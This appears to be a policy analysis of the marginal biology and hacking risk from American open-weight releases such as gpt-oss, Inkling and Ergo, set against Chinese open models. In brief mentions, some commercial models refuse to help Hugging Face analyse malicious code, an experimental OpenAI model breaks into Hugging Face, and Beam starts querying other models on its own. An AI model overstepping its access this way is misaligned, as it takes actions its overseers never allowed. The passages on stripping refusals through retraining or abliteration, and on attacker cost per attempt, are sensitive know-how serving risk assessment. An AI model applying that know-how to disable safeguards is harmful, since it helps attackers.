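**Gryphon Free Response** requires long written answers about the same stages, and it is the only one of the four tests that many models refuse to take. The published gpt-oss refused so consistently that it scored zero. After retraining, it scored 71.5, and Wallace and colleagues consider its differences from the three Chinese models to be within the noise. OpenAI roughly estimates that human experts would score 20%, and even the weakest Chinese model had scored more than three times that.

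**ProtocolQA** has 108 questions, each based on a published laboratory procedure with a serious mistake added. The model is given the experiment's outcome and has to explain how to fix the procedure. The biology version did slightly better than DeepSeek, but much worse than o3 or the median expert, who scored 42%.

For **TroubleshootingBench**, a new test, OpenAI asked scientists to write out procedures they had used in the lab that couldn't be found online, then introduce realistic mistakes. A model therefore can't do well by remembering a published answer. The biology version of gpt-oss scored 7.3 points higher than DeepSeek, the best of the three Chinese models. Even the released version beat all three by a statistically significant margin. Every model scored below an expert at the 80th percentile, who would score 36.4%.

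SecureBio separately ran four tests on virology, dangerous pathogens, molecular biology and rare expert knowledge. Wallace and colleagues report that the retrained gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access. The DeepSeek score came from Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial service that Perplexity had apparently built on a DeepSeek model. SecureBio's experts also questioned the models by hand and set them longer tasks. OpenAI reports that, based on all the results, these experts judged the retrained gpt-oss better than DeepSeek but less reliable and thorough than o3.

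### How much of the lead came from the extra training

OpenAI had trained the biology version for this kind of test and given it a web browser, advantages the Chinese models didn't have. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore underestimated the worst someone could do with the Chinese models. The comparison thus overstates how much gpt-oss added, which strengthens OpenAI's conclusion that it added little.

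A fairer comparison is between the Chinese models and the refusal-free gpt-oss without a browser. The table below shows how far gpt-oss scored above the best Chinese model on each test, with zero where it scored no higher. The last column shows how much the biology version would have added if DeepSeek R1-0528 had been the only Chinese model.

| Test | Biology version, against all three | Refusal-free version, against all three | Biology version, against DeepSeek only |
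|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | 1.1 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Gryphon Free Response | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ProtocolQA | 4.4 | 0 | 4.4 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 7.3 | 5.3 | 7.3 |

In the fairer comparison, gpt-oss keeps a lead only on TroubleshootingBench. The other leads would also disappear if the Chinese models gained as many points from the same training and browser as gpt-oss did. Nobody knows whether they would, because OpenAI did not retrain every comparison model, saying it lacked the capacity.

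The ProtocolQA lead of 4.4 points is doubtful for another reason. The released gpt-oss scored 26.5 and the refusal-free version 22.5, even though the released version never refused ProtocolQA questions. Either removing refusals reduced the model's ability or the scores vary by several points by chance. The lead is hardly larger than this 4-point difference.

The lead gpt-oss has over DeepSeek on TroubleshootingBench is harder to dismiss. Extra training and web access raised gpt-oss's score by only 2 points, so similar treatment would probably not have been enough for DeepSeek to catch up. Of the four tests, this one also comes closest to practical laboratory skill, which the NTIA report named as a barrier for would-be attackers. But gpt-oss still got about three-quarters of the questions wrong, and its 5.3-point lead amounts to about three more correct answers out of 52. The procedures also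 come from the scientists' ordinary work rather than from weapons programmes.

OpenAI's statement that gpt-oss may add a small amount of new capability in biology is therefore reasonable. The improvement is mostly in finding out why an experiment has failed, which gpt-oss does somewhat better.

### The effect of two Chinese releases in July

OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. It added Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking to its comparisons when they came out during its testing. SecureBio had already finished its own tests, so those didn't include either new model.

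OpenAI writes that gpt-oss-120b did not significantly advance the state of the art in biology because the two new models had advanced so far. Without those two, OpenAI's retrained model would have beaten the best available open model by 4 to 7 points on three of OpenAI's own four tests, and by 3 to 5 points on SecureBio's. DeepSeek would have been ahead only on Gryphon Free Response.

The new models mattered less than this suggests, though. Kimi K2 cut the lead on Tacit Knowledge from 7.0 points to 1.1, but neither new model cut it on ProtocolQA or TroubleshootingBench, where DeepSeek remained the strongest Chinese model. DeepSeek alone also matched the refusal-free gpt-oss, which is the fairer comparison, on every test except TroubleshootingBench.

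OpenAI never said how many points would count as a significant advance, so it is impossible to know whether it would have reached a different verdict in June. It might have released gpt-oss anyway, since it had also concluded that the model fell short of High capability, a finding that didn't depend on the Chinese models. But the added risk it reported for the same model would probably have been larger.

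### Filtering biology out of the training data

OpenAI also tried to limit gpt-oss's exposure to dangerous biology during training. It removed hazardous material from the training data with filters it had made for GPT-4o, and it cut its use of several biology datasets by about half. If this had worked well, gpt-oss would have been weaker in biology than its general ability suggests, and releasing it would have added less misuse risk.

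Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability that had trained on about twice as much biology data. They removed both models' refusals in the same way. The two models did about equally well, even though the extra data should have given o4-mini an advantage in biology.

Wallace and colleagues take this as a possible sign that attackers could not quickly improve gpt-oss by restoring the missing biology knowledge. But they also list restoring the filtered-out documents as one way to make the model more capable than they did. The comparison with o4-mini checked the smaller datasets, and it provides little evidence about whether the filters removed the most dangerous documents.

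Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discusses the filtering in *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model (GPT-oss-120b)*. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. He guesses that the filtering did very little, though he gives a 40% chance that it had a big effect. He had hoped that removing texts on virology would greatly lower the model's score on virology questions, but he saw no sign of that.

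A reader who replied to Greenblatt points out that OpenAI did not disclose how much data it removed or how sophisticated its filters were. Outsiders therefore can't tell why the filters made no visible difference in gpt-oss.

### Hacking

The hacking version gained little from its extra training. It did slightly better than the original gpt-oss on professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error. Even with 12 attempts at each challenge, it scored 3 percentage points below o3.

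OpenAI also tested the models on five simulated networks, four of which it rated easy and one medium. The models had to carry out a whole attack, for instance by exploiting several weaknesses in an online shop and moving from one machine to another. Every model scored 0% without hints. Wallace and colleagues imply that some attempts with hints succeeded, but OpenAI writes that none did.

Removing refusals and adding a browser accounted for most of the improvement in biology, but they helped little with hacking. The original gpt-oss never refused OpenAI's hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The hacking version also had a browser, but it didn't try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%.

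The model failed mostly because it wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early, rather than because it lacked security knowledge. Wallace and colleagues tried several other ways to improve its performance, and none added more than 4 points.

An attacker can also keep trying. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. That might be practical for a well-funded group using its own computers to search open-source code for flaws. On a live network, so many failed attempts would probably alert the defenders.

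These results support OpenAI's view that gpt-oss was not highly capable at hacking in August 2025. They do not show how it compared with Chinese open models, because OpenAI compared it only with o3. Wallace and colleagues explain that they chose o3 because even the best closed models were still well below High capability in hacking. If o3 is below that threshold, a weaker model should be too.

That argument is about absolute risk, and it leaves open whether gpt-oss was better or worse at hacking than Kimi K2, and so whether it added anything to what people could already download. One hint comes from SWE-bench Verified, a general programming test of fixing software faults. gpt-oss-120b scored 62.4% in OpenAI's own tests, compared with 65.8% for Kimi K2. But the set-ups may have differed, and general scores can be poor predictors of hacking skill, as Kimi K3 later showed.

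The case that gpt-oss added little is stronger when it is compared with closed models. All its versions scored below o3, which anyone could already pay to use. o3 refused only 0.7% of the hacking tasks, so its safeguards would hardly have hindered an attacker in these tests. But the tasks were contest puzzles and practice networks, and o3 might have refused more often if asked for help with a real target.

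### The outside review

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its methods: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. By OpenAI's count, the three made 22 recommendations, and it acted on 11 of them.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked 6 as urgent. OpenAI counts 9 of the 17 as adopted, but METR's own table adds up to 8. The review improved the tests. An earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated how well models did, so OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models. OpenAI also added training material on faulty laboratory procedures, where gpt-oss was furthest behind the experts.

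METR considered only whether someone could retrain gpt-oss to reach High capability, not whether releasing the weights was a good idea. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 working days, and its assumptions excluded attackers with more resources than the one it had imagined. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and then publishes the new weights. Others could then misuse that model, even if the start-up meant no harm.

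METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR says it did not change its conclusions, but it removed a comparison between the published paper and an earlier draft because OpenAI asked it to.

METR's main remaining concern was the High threshold. It asked OpenAI to publish clear criteria, such as which expert scores a model would have to beat. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not disclose them or explain why it chose them. Outsiders can see that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most of the tests, and that OpenAI judged o3 to be below High, but they can't check how close either model was to the threshold.

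ProtocolQA may have been especially important to that judgement. METR noted that o3 had beaten the expert score on three of the four biology tests it considered, all except ProtocolQA. The biology version of gpt-oss scored 11 points below o3 on ProtocolQA, so if that test was decisive, gpt-oss had some margin. But this is a guess about how OpenAI weighed the results.

### Whether the tests support a small marginal risk

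In the 2026 conference version of their paper, Wallace and colleagues conclude that the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss "is limited". The scores support only the narrower claim that gpt-oss was not much better than existing open models at answering biology questions. The conclusion about harm follows only if the tests reflect what an attacker needs.

Most of the tests were harmless substitutes for dangerous work, and OpenAI gave this as a reason for rejecting one of the reviewers' urgent recommendations. The reviewers had suggested scoring a closed model's refusals as zero, then replacing them with an open model's answers, to measure how much the open model would help someone whom the closed model refused. OpenAI answered that closed models refused hardly any of its questions outside Gryphon Free Response, so the result would reveal little about real malicious tasks.

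Written questions also don't test physical skills. One reader with laboratory experience, replying to Greenblatt, gives examples such as holding a pipette without contaminating the sample and judging how hard to crush cells. A model might score well on every biology test and still be unable to teach these skills to a beginner. If so, OpenAI's tests overestimate the danger from all the models, and a difference of a few points between two of them may not matter in practice.

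The tests could also miss danger. Wallace and colleagues say they used fairly little training data and simple tools, so a determined attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did. They also compared models only by their scores, which leaves out factors such as how often a model makes things up. A beginner who can't recognise a false answer might be worse off with a model that invents facts. OpenAI found that gpt-oss-120b, without web access, gave wrong answers to 78% of the questions in one test of factual knowledge, compared with 75% for o4-mini. OpenAI gave no such figures for the Chinese models.

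Greenblatt accepts that the evaluations strongly indicate gpt-oss is not much better than other open models at helping people with biological weapons, but he doubts that the evaluations rule out High capability. He thinks there is about a 25% chance that gpt-oss will in retrospect seem to have met OpenAI's threshold, and about a 35% chance for o3. OpenAI had already decided in July 2025 to treat ChatGPT Agent as High in biology.

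He also guesses that the release will cause about 2,000 additional deaths from bioterrorism in expectation, meaning averaged over everything that might happen. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack that kills 2 million people would produce the same figure. He thinks the number would be higher if OpenAI were the only company publishing such models. This is a personal guess rather than a modeled estimate, but it shows that someone can agree with OpenAI about the test scores and still think the added harm is large.

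Greenblatt nevertheless tentatively supports the release, because he expects it to prevent more deaths than it causes in the long run and thinks open models like this one help safety researchers. He mainly objects to treating the comparison with other open models as the central question, since each developer could use it to justify a race to the bottom. Wallace and colleagues also advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, so that a series of small advances does not bring open models to a dangerous level.

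## What did the American releases of 2026 add?

Before releasing Inkling in July 2026, Thinking Machines tested it for dangerous skills, with and without its refusals, and concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk. This conclusion is probably right, although the company's account of the tests gives no scores. The results reported at launch for the year's other main American open models are mostly about programming. On these tests, the American models generally scored below the best Chinese ones until December, when Amazon's Ergo beat Kimi K3.1 Pro on a software engineering test that Amazon had built. Programming scores are an uncertain predictor of hacking ability and a worse predictor of ability in biology, so these results suggest but don't prove that the releases added little risk.

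### A baseline that kept rising

How much each American model could add depended on when it came out. For each release, the table shows the best score any Chinese open model had by then on ExploitBench, the test described earlier of turning known browser flaws into working attacks.

| American model | Weights | Best Chinese open model on ExploitBench | Evidence about the American model |
|---|---|---|---|
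| Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia) | Out by mid-July | GLM-5.2: 24.4% | Intelligence Index: 38, against 51 for GLM-5.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | Out by July | GLM-5.2: 24.4% | Intelligence Index: 29, against 51 for GLM-5.2 |
| Inkling (Thinking Machines) | 15 July | GLM-5.2: 24.4% | Biology and hacking tests, also with refusals removed; developer found it comparable to existing open models |
| Inkling-Small (Thinking Machines) | 30 July | Kimi K3: 32.2% | Same tests and same finding as for Inkling |
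| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | 15 October | GLM-5.3: 54.4% | Passed Meta's own release criteria |
| Beam (Reflection AI) | Planned for October | GLM-5.3: 54.4% | Safety results promised with the weights |
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | Planned for mid-November | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 74.7% | Outside safety testing still under way at launch |
| Ergo (Amazon) | 1 December | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 74.7% | Amazon's coding results, some ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro |

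The Chinese baseline tripled in less than four months. An American model that scored 45% would have added about 20 points to that baseline in mid-July and nothing by October. Part of the rise may come from differences in testing, because the two later scores are from the developers' own tests.

Nemotron 3 Ultra and Gemma 4 31B were so far behind GLM-5.2 in general ability that neither is likely to have been the best open model at hacking. But their low general scores don't prove that they added nothing in hacking or biology.

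### How Thinking Machines assessed Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling is the best case for checking a developer's reasoning, because the company set out both its tests and its argument. Its *Inkling* (2026) announced the 975-billion-parameter model together with its full weights. Its *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) gives 30 July as the smaller version's release date. The company later explained both release decisions in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*.

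Neither model was among the most capable available, so the company mainly considered whether the weights would add material risk beyond that from existing open models. It thought being less capable than the best existing model was important but not enough, because a model might also add risk by being easier to customise or obtain, or by handling images and sound as well as text.

The company ran its own tests in three groups. The first covered hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and tested the models' knowledge and their ability to apply it in realistic settings. The second covered harmful requests more broadly, including tasks that involve using tools. The third paired harmful prompts with similar-looking harmless ones, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. In all three groups, both models' results were in line with other open models' results.

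Four outside organisations tested Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling before its release. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tried to draw out dangerous capabilities in hacking and weapons. Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage, Scale AI for breaches of the company's rules, and Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users. According to Thinking Machines Lab, none of them found capabilities that would meaningfully increase risk beyond that of existing open models, or safeguards that were meaningfully weaker than those models' safeguards.

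The company then retrained both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated the weapons and hacking tests. NVIDIA's *thinkingmachines inkling*, a page for developers who want to run the model, also lists safety tests of versions with suppressed refusals. These versions gave no new help with the dangerous tasks and were comparable to existing open models.

From these results the company argued in four steps:

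1. Neither model is more capable in the dangerous domains than the best open models already available.
2. Neither makes those capabilities much easier to get, because people can already download models that are as strong or stronger.
3. Removing the refusals does not reveal much greater capability.
4. Defenders already have to deal with models at this level or above.

It therefore judged that publishing the weights would probably not increase the risk from open models by a material amount.

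### Whether the conclusion follows

If the four statements are true, the conclusion about marginal risk follows. The argument also avoids a gap in OpenAI's case for gpt-oss, where OpenAI compared the model's hacking skills only with those of a closed model. Thinking Machines removed the refusals and then compared Inkling with open models in both hacking and weapons-related skills.

The first statement is the hardest to check because the company says its models were "comparable" to other open models without naming those models or giving the scores. If the best Chinese model scored 50 on a biology test, Inkling could be called comparable at 47, which would add nothing, or at 52, which would add two points. The company separately says that neither of its models extends the frontier of dangerous capability. The argument depends on this claim, but readers cannot verify it.

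Thinking Machines Lab's model card for Inkling is more specific about general ability. The open models it compares Inkling with are Nemotron 3 Ultra and four Chinese ones: Kimi K2.5, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The scores date from 14 July, the day before release. The set was sensible because it included GLM-5.2, which the British and American institutes considered the best open model at hacking as of June. If the company used the same models in its dangerous-capability tests, it had the right baseline. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found the card much shorter than he had come to expect from American AI companies.

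The third statement depends on how hard Thinking Machines tried to draw out the models' capabilities. The company describes the retraining as a study of worst-case capabilities, but the only change it reports is making the models comply. OpenAI also gave gpt-oss extra biology training and a web browser, and the model scored higher than it had with only its refusals removed. A determined attacker could therefore probably get more out of Inkling than Thinking Machines did.

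This matters less for marginal risk than for absolute risk. An attacker could give a Chinese model the same training, and if both models improved equally, the difference between them would stay the same. This conclusion would fail only if Inkling gained noticeably more from the training than its Chinese rivals, which is plausible because Thinking Machines built Inkling for customers to retrain. The company says it considered this possibility but reports no measurement of it.

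The second statement is weaker for Inkling-Small than for Inkling. When Inkling-Small came out, no open model of its size or smaller had a higher general score, so someone who couldn't run anything larger may have gained something from it.

The company also doesn't define "material", just as OpenAI never said how many points would count as a significant advance. A reader can't tell whether a five-point lead in biology would have stopped the release.

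Despite these gaps, the conclusion is believable because Inkling was well behind the Chinese models in general ability. It scored 10 points below GLM-5.2 on the Intelligence Index, and Inkling-Small was 17 points behind Kimi K3 when it came out. To overtake the Chinese models on dangerous tasks, Inkling would have had to be unusually good at them relative to its general ability, and neither the company nor its outside testers reported any sign of that. This is the closest any of these releases comes to a finding of no added capability, but it rests on the developer's summary rather than published scores.

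### Inkling 2 Small and the use of a delay

Thinking Machines Lab expected the balance to change as its models approached the frontier, and proposed releasing them in stages. A company might first offer a model through its own service, then let customers retrain it there, and publish the weights last, keeping control of the model until then. The stages are meant to produce evidence, and they need not end with open weights.

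Thinking Machines Lab followed this approach with its next generation. It launched Inkling 2 Small on 5 November with closed weights (*Introducing Inkling 2 Small*, 2026). Customers could retrain the model on Tinker, the company's training service, but could not download the retrained version. The company planned to publish the full weights the following week, once outside safety testing was finished.

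A delay like this is useful because the company can stop the release if testers find something serious. It does not change how much the weights add once they are out, since an attacker ends up with the same file. Thinking Machines evidently expected the testers to find nothing serious, because it announced the week of the release before they had finished. A single week also gives defenders little time to use the model to find and fix flaws, which is one of the company's stated reasons for releasing in stages.

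The earlier argument also holds by a smaller margin for this model. Thinking Machines Lab compares Inkling 2 Small with three Chinese open models on six tests of coding and AI research. At least one Chinese model scored higher on each test, but often only slightly. On SWEBench Pro v2, a test of difficult software problems, Inkling 2 Small scored 86.3% and Kimi K3 scored 88.2%.

On PMPP-Hard, which gives a model 10 hours to speed up programs that run on graphics processors, Inkling 2 Small solved an average of 54.25 of 69 tasks, compared with 60.5 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 52.5 for GLM-5.3. Z.AI had held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of its hacking skills, so Inkling 2 Small's slightly higher score would have been a reason for concern in August. But by November people could also download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored well above both.

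### Beam's missing safety results

Reflection AI, an American start-up that two former Google DeepMind researchers founded in 2024, announced its open-weight model Beam on 5 October. The company planned to publish the weights later that month, along with a technical report and a model card, according to Mynavi News' *米Reflection、オープンウェイトAI「Beam」発表 中国製モデルに推論効率で挑む* (2026).

Beam was about as good at programming as GLM-5.2, which had been available since June. Help Net Security's *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026) reports that Beam scored 80.1 on Terminal Bench, a test of command-line work. GLM-5.2 scored 81.0, Kimi K3 88.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 90.6. If Beam is also about as good as GLM-5.2 at hacking, it would add nothing, because GLM-5.3 is far better.

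Reflection was still testing Beam for safety when it announced the model, and promised to publish the results with the weights. It also trained a second version of the model for safety and combined it with the first. That could make Beam refuse harmful requests more often, but it would not reduce what an attacker could do with Beam after retraining it to comply.

The company has promised to publish the safety tests themselves, which may be more useful than the results because other researchers could run them on Chinese models. That would give outsiders the direct comparison with Inkling that they lack.

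Beam's training also suggests that a model can learn skills its developer didn't teach it. Help Net Security reports that Beam's browsing scores rose during a training stage with no browsing tasks. When it had web access, it began looking up other language models and sending them questions. A model trained to write software could likewise get better at hacking without its developer intending it, so leaving hacking tasks out of the training doesn't guarantee that the model lacks the skill.

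### Meta's two releases

Meta released the small open model Muse Glimmer in August and Muse Spark Open on 15 October, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. Glimmer has 30 billion parameters and Muse Spark Open has 816 billion.

Meta kept its more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed. According to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, Alexandr Wang of Meta said that the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. This policy limits how much Meta's open releases can add, but a model weaker than Muse Wonder could still be better than every open Chinese one.

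Meta made Muse Spark Open from Muse Spark 1.2 and added safety training because it would have no control over how people used the weights. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026) reports Meta's statement that the model passed release criteria based on the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. The statement implies that Meta considered the risk acceptable, but it doesn't show how the model compared with GLM-5.3. An attacker may also be able to undo the extra safety training.

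Meta called Muse Spark Open the most capable American open model. Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) notes that this claim comes from Meta's own tests. The article gives a more mixed picture, in which the model scored 76.4 on a programming test, below Kimi K3's 85, but did better on a test of choosing and using tools.

The tool result may be relevant to hacking, because mishandling tools was one of the main reasons gpt-oss failed at OpenAI's hacking tasks. A model with average programming skills and very good tool use might be better at hacking than its programming scores suggest. But Muse Spark Open would have had to beat GLM-5.3, which was much better at hacking than Kimi K3, to add any capability.

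### Ergo

On 1 December, Amazon released Ergo, a model with 1.1 trillion parameters that anyone can download from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. It is the first of these American models that can credibly be called better than the best Chinese open model at something close to a dangerous skill.

Amazon says that Ergo came first among American open models on all seven of its coding tests, and first or second among all the open models it compared (Business Standard, *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*). Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on three of the tests (DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and ProgramBench), so Ergo may have led all the open models compared on as many as four.

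Ergo's best result was on FMR-Bench, which Amazon made from software tasks in its own businesses. It scored 65.4, ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro but behind the closed GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Amazon kept these tasks out of the training data, so Ergo can't simply have memorised the answers. But Amazon developed Ergo for this kind of work, so it may have an advantage on Amazon's tasks that it would not have elsewhere, as Kimi's three wins on other benchmarks suggest.

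Amazon also compared the two models before the final stages of training, by measuring how well each predicted computer code it had not seen. According to Mint, Ergo scored 0.1559 nats per byte and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 0.1564 (lower is better). The two were practically equal, with a difference of about 0.3%.

All these figures are Amazon's, and Business Today's *Amazon releases Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter AI model* notes that independent tests had not yet caught up. Taken at face value, the figures show that Ergo slightly improved what open models can do in software engineering. They don't show any improvement in hacking, where the strongest existing open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro.

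### From programming scores to dangerous skills

American open models quickly closed most of the gap with Chinese ones in programming during the autumn. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, Beam was 29.8 points behind the best Chinese open model when it was announced in early October. Muse Spark Open was about 14 points behind ten days later, Inkling 2 Small about 6 in November, and Ergo 3.7 in December. These scores come from different companies and possibly different test set-ups, so only the overall trend is reliable.

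General scores become less useful for judging marginal risk as the gap shrinks. In July, Inkling was far enough behind that it was unlikely to lead in hacking. Ergo is only slightly behind on DeepSWE, so an ordinary difference in training could easily put it ahead on a test of hacking.

Ergo and Kimi K3.1 Pro may differ in this way because Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from the training of Kimi's open version to make it worse at hacking. If Amazon did nothing similar, Ergo could be about as good as Kimi at programming and better at hacking. An American release could then add more risk than it would have if Moonshot had kept that material. But the open version of Kimi still had a high ExploitBench score, and Amazon may have filtered Ergo's training data too.

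General scores are even less informative about biology. Thinking Machines Lab argues that much dangerous biological knowledge consists of specific findings, such as which reagents and conditions work, and that models learn these from particular documents rather than by reasoning. It cites research in which removing such documents from the training data lowered scores on tests of harmful capability and left other abilities intact. The company regards the effectiveness of such filtering as an open question, since a capable model might work out the missing facts, and OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss had no visible effect.

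If the argument is right, a model's biology skills depend heavily on what its developer left in the training data. An American model could then be well behind Kimi K3.1 Pro at programming but contain more information about pathogens, or the reverse. A developer could check which model is stronger in biology by removing the refusals from its own model and the best Chinese one, then giving both the same tests. The same comparison on ExploitBench would show whether Ergo's strength in software engineering carries over to hacking.

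## Can an American model add risk without being more capable?

An American open model can add risk even if it scores no higher than a Chinese one. It might run on cheaper hardware, cost less per attempt or need less work to retrain, or it might reach people who can't or won't use a Chinese model. In August 2025 OpenAI's gpt-oss had such an advantage because it was the best choice for someone with a single machine. Chinese developers have since caught up in most of these respects, though Amazon's Ergo may be an exception. American models may also have stronger safeguards, but these mostly prevent casual misuse.

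Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, reports that Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that restricting American developers is unlikely to keep comparable capabilities from malicious actors once such models are freely available. This is convincing for attackers who can use any model equally well, but many can't. Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The choice between two equally capable models matters only to attackers who are short of one of these and would need less of it with one model than with the other.

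### Memory and hardware

The memory a model needs depends mainly on its number of parameters. The table shows the memory needed for the weights alone if they are heavily compressed, to half a byte per parameter. Running the model takes some additional memory.

| Model | Country | Parameters (billions) | Memory for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | US | 21 | 11 GB |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | China | 27 | 14 GB |
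| Muse Glimmer | US | 30 | 15 GB |
| GLM-5.3 | China | 320 | 160 GB |
| GLM-5.2 | China | 753 | 380 GB |
| Ergo | US | 1,100 | 550 GB |
| Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro | China | 2,800 | 1,400 GB |

OpenAI says gpt-oss-20b can run in 16 GB of memory, which many laptops have. GLM-5.2 needs a data-centre server. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI ran a version with one byte per parameter on Nvidia H200, B200 and B300 chips. The weights of that version would fill more than five H200s, which have 141 GB of memory each.

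Someone without such a server can pay a company to run the model. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* gives the price of GLM-5.2 as $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. But the company can keep records, filter requests and ban customers. A small model is therefore most useful to an attacker who has little money and wants to hide his activity. A state or a large criminal group can afford to run even Kimi K3 privately.

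In August 2025, gpt-oss-20b probably did add to what the attacker with one laptop could do. Meta's Muse Glimmer, which came out a year later, is less likely to have done so. It is slightly larger than Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, which came out at about the same time, so it saves no memory. It would help this attacker only if it were better than Qwen at something dangerous or easier to retrain.

Among the large models, Ergo could add risk without being more capable than Kimi K3.1 Pro, because it needs less hardware. It is nearly as good as Kimi at programming and less than half the size. A server with eight H200 chips has about 1,130 GB of memory, which is enough for a compressed Ergo but not for a compressed Kimi. GLM-5.3 would also fit easily, but it is well behind Kimi at hacking. If Ergo matched Kimi at hacking, a group with one such server could privately run a model that good at hacking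 for the first time, even though the best open models had not become more capable. Nobody has published a hacking score for Ergo, so this is only a possibility.

An American model's advantage from being smaller can also disappear quickly. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, less than half as many as GLM-5.2, but it is much better at hacking.

### Cost per attempt

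Two models that succeed equally often on a single try are not equally useful if one of them is cheaper. Suppose both have a 2% chance of finding a way into a system each time they try, and an attacker has $100 to spend. At $2 per attempt he can try 50 times, which gives him about a 64% chance of at least one success. At $1 he can try 100 times, and his chance rises to about 87%. (These numbers are invented, and they assume that the attempts are independent.)

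A cheaper model matters most to criminals who look for weak points across many targets, since they lose little when an attempt fails. It matters much less to someone who has to avoid being noticed. In biology, laboratory work is likely to cost far more than the model's answers, so a cheaper model would hardly change what an attacker can do.

Chinese open models are already cheap, and Hall describes them as attractive alternatives to the more expensive closed American systems. An American open model would have to be very cheap to undercut them. Even without a lower price per token, it could save an attacker money by solving a task in fewer steps. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that in 2025 one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. However, most of the American models CAISI tested were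 closed, and DeepSeek has since released newer models.

### Ease of retraining

Smaller models are easier to retrain as well as to run, since retraining a model takes more memory than running it. OpenAI says people can retrain gpt-oss-20b on consumer hardware and gpt-oss-120b on a single server of H100 chips. That would help skilled attackers who have specialist data but little computing power, such as a small team with its own collection of unpublished software flaws.

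Attackers who only want to remove a model's refusals don't need to retrain it. CAISI mentions abliteration, which finds the pattern of internal activity associated with refusing and edits the weights to suppress it. Attackers can also download a version someone else has already altered. Ease of retraining therefore matters most to attackers who want to teach a model new skills, who are probably a small share of the total.

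This group might prefer Inkling, which Thinking Machines built for retraining. But the company controls its own retraining service, which makes it a poor place to build a hacking tool, so an attacker would need their own hardware.

### Strength in one domain

Models with similar general scores can differ in a skill that an attacker wants. CAISI found GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly equal on graduate-level science questions (91.4% and 90.4%) and on fixing software faults (75.3% and 73.6%). On difficult capture-the-flag challenges, GLM-5.2 scored 39.3% and DeepSeek about 32%, though CAISI estimated DeepSeek's result from a sample of the tasks.

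Developers can create such differences deliberately. Z.AI trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports. An American developer could do the same and produce a model that ranks below Kimi K3.1 Pro overall but is more capable at hacking, which is the domain that matters in this case.

An attacker who knows little about the field has the most to gain from a specialised model, because it supplies knowledge he lacks. An expert could make up for some of a weaker model's mistakes. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Cambridge, told Hall that much of the danger comes from the harness, the software that lets a model run code and open files. A team that has built a good harness can try several models in it and keep the one that works best.

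### Organisations that avoid Chinese models

Some governments and companies refuse or hesitate to use Chinese models, so an American model might be the first capable open model they install. This could help a dishonest employee, or an intruder who uses whatever software is already on the network. It makes no difference to an outside attacker, who can download a Chinese model without the organisation's approval.

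Chinese models have hosts too. According to Mozilla's figures, which Hall cites, seven of the ten most-used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives customers access to many models, were Chinese and open-weight. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 both come with the MIT licence, which permits commercial use, so companies can legally host them.

American organisations use Chinese models when they need to. After an experimental OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face tried to investigate with commercial American models, but some refused to analyse the malicious code, so it used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 instead. A capable American open model could have done the same job for defenders who distrust Chinese software, so releasing one would have a benefit even if it gave attackers nothing new.

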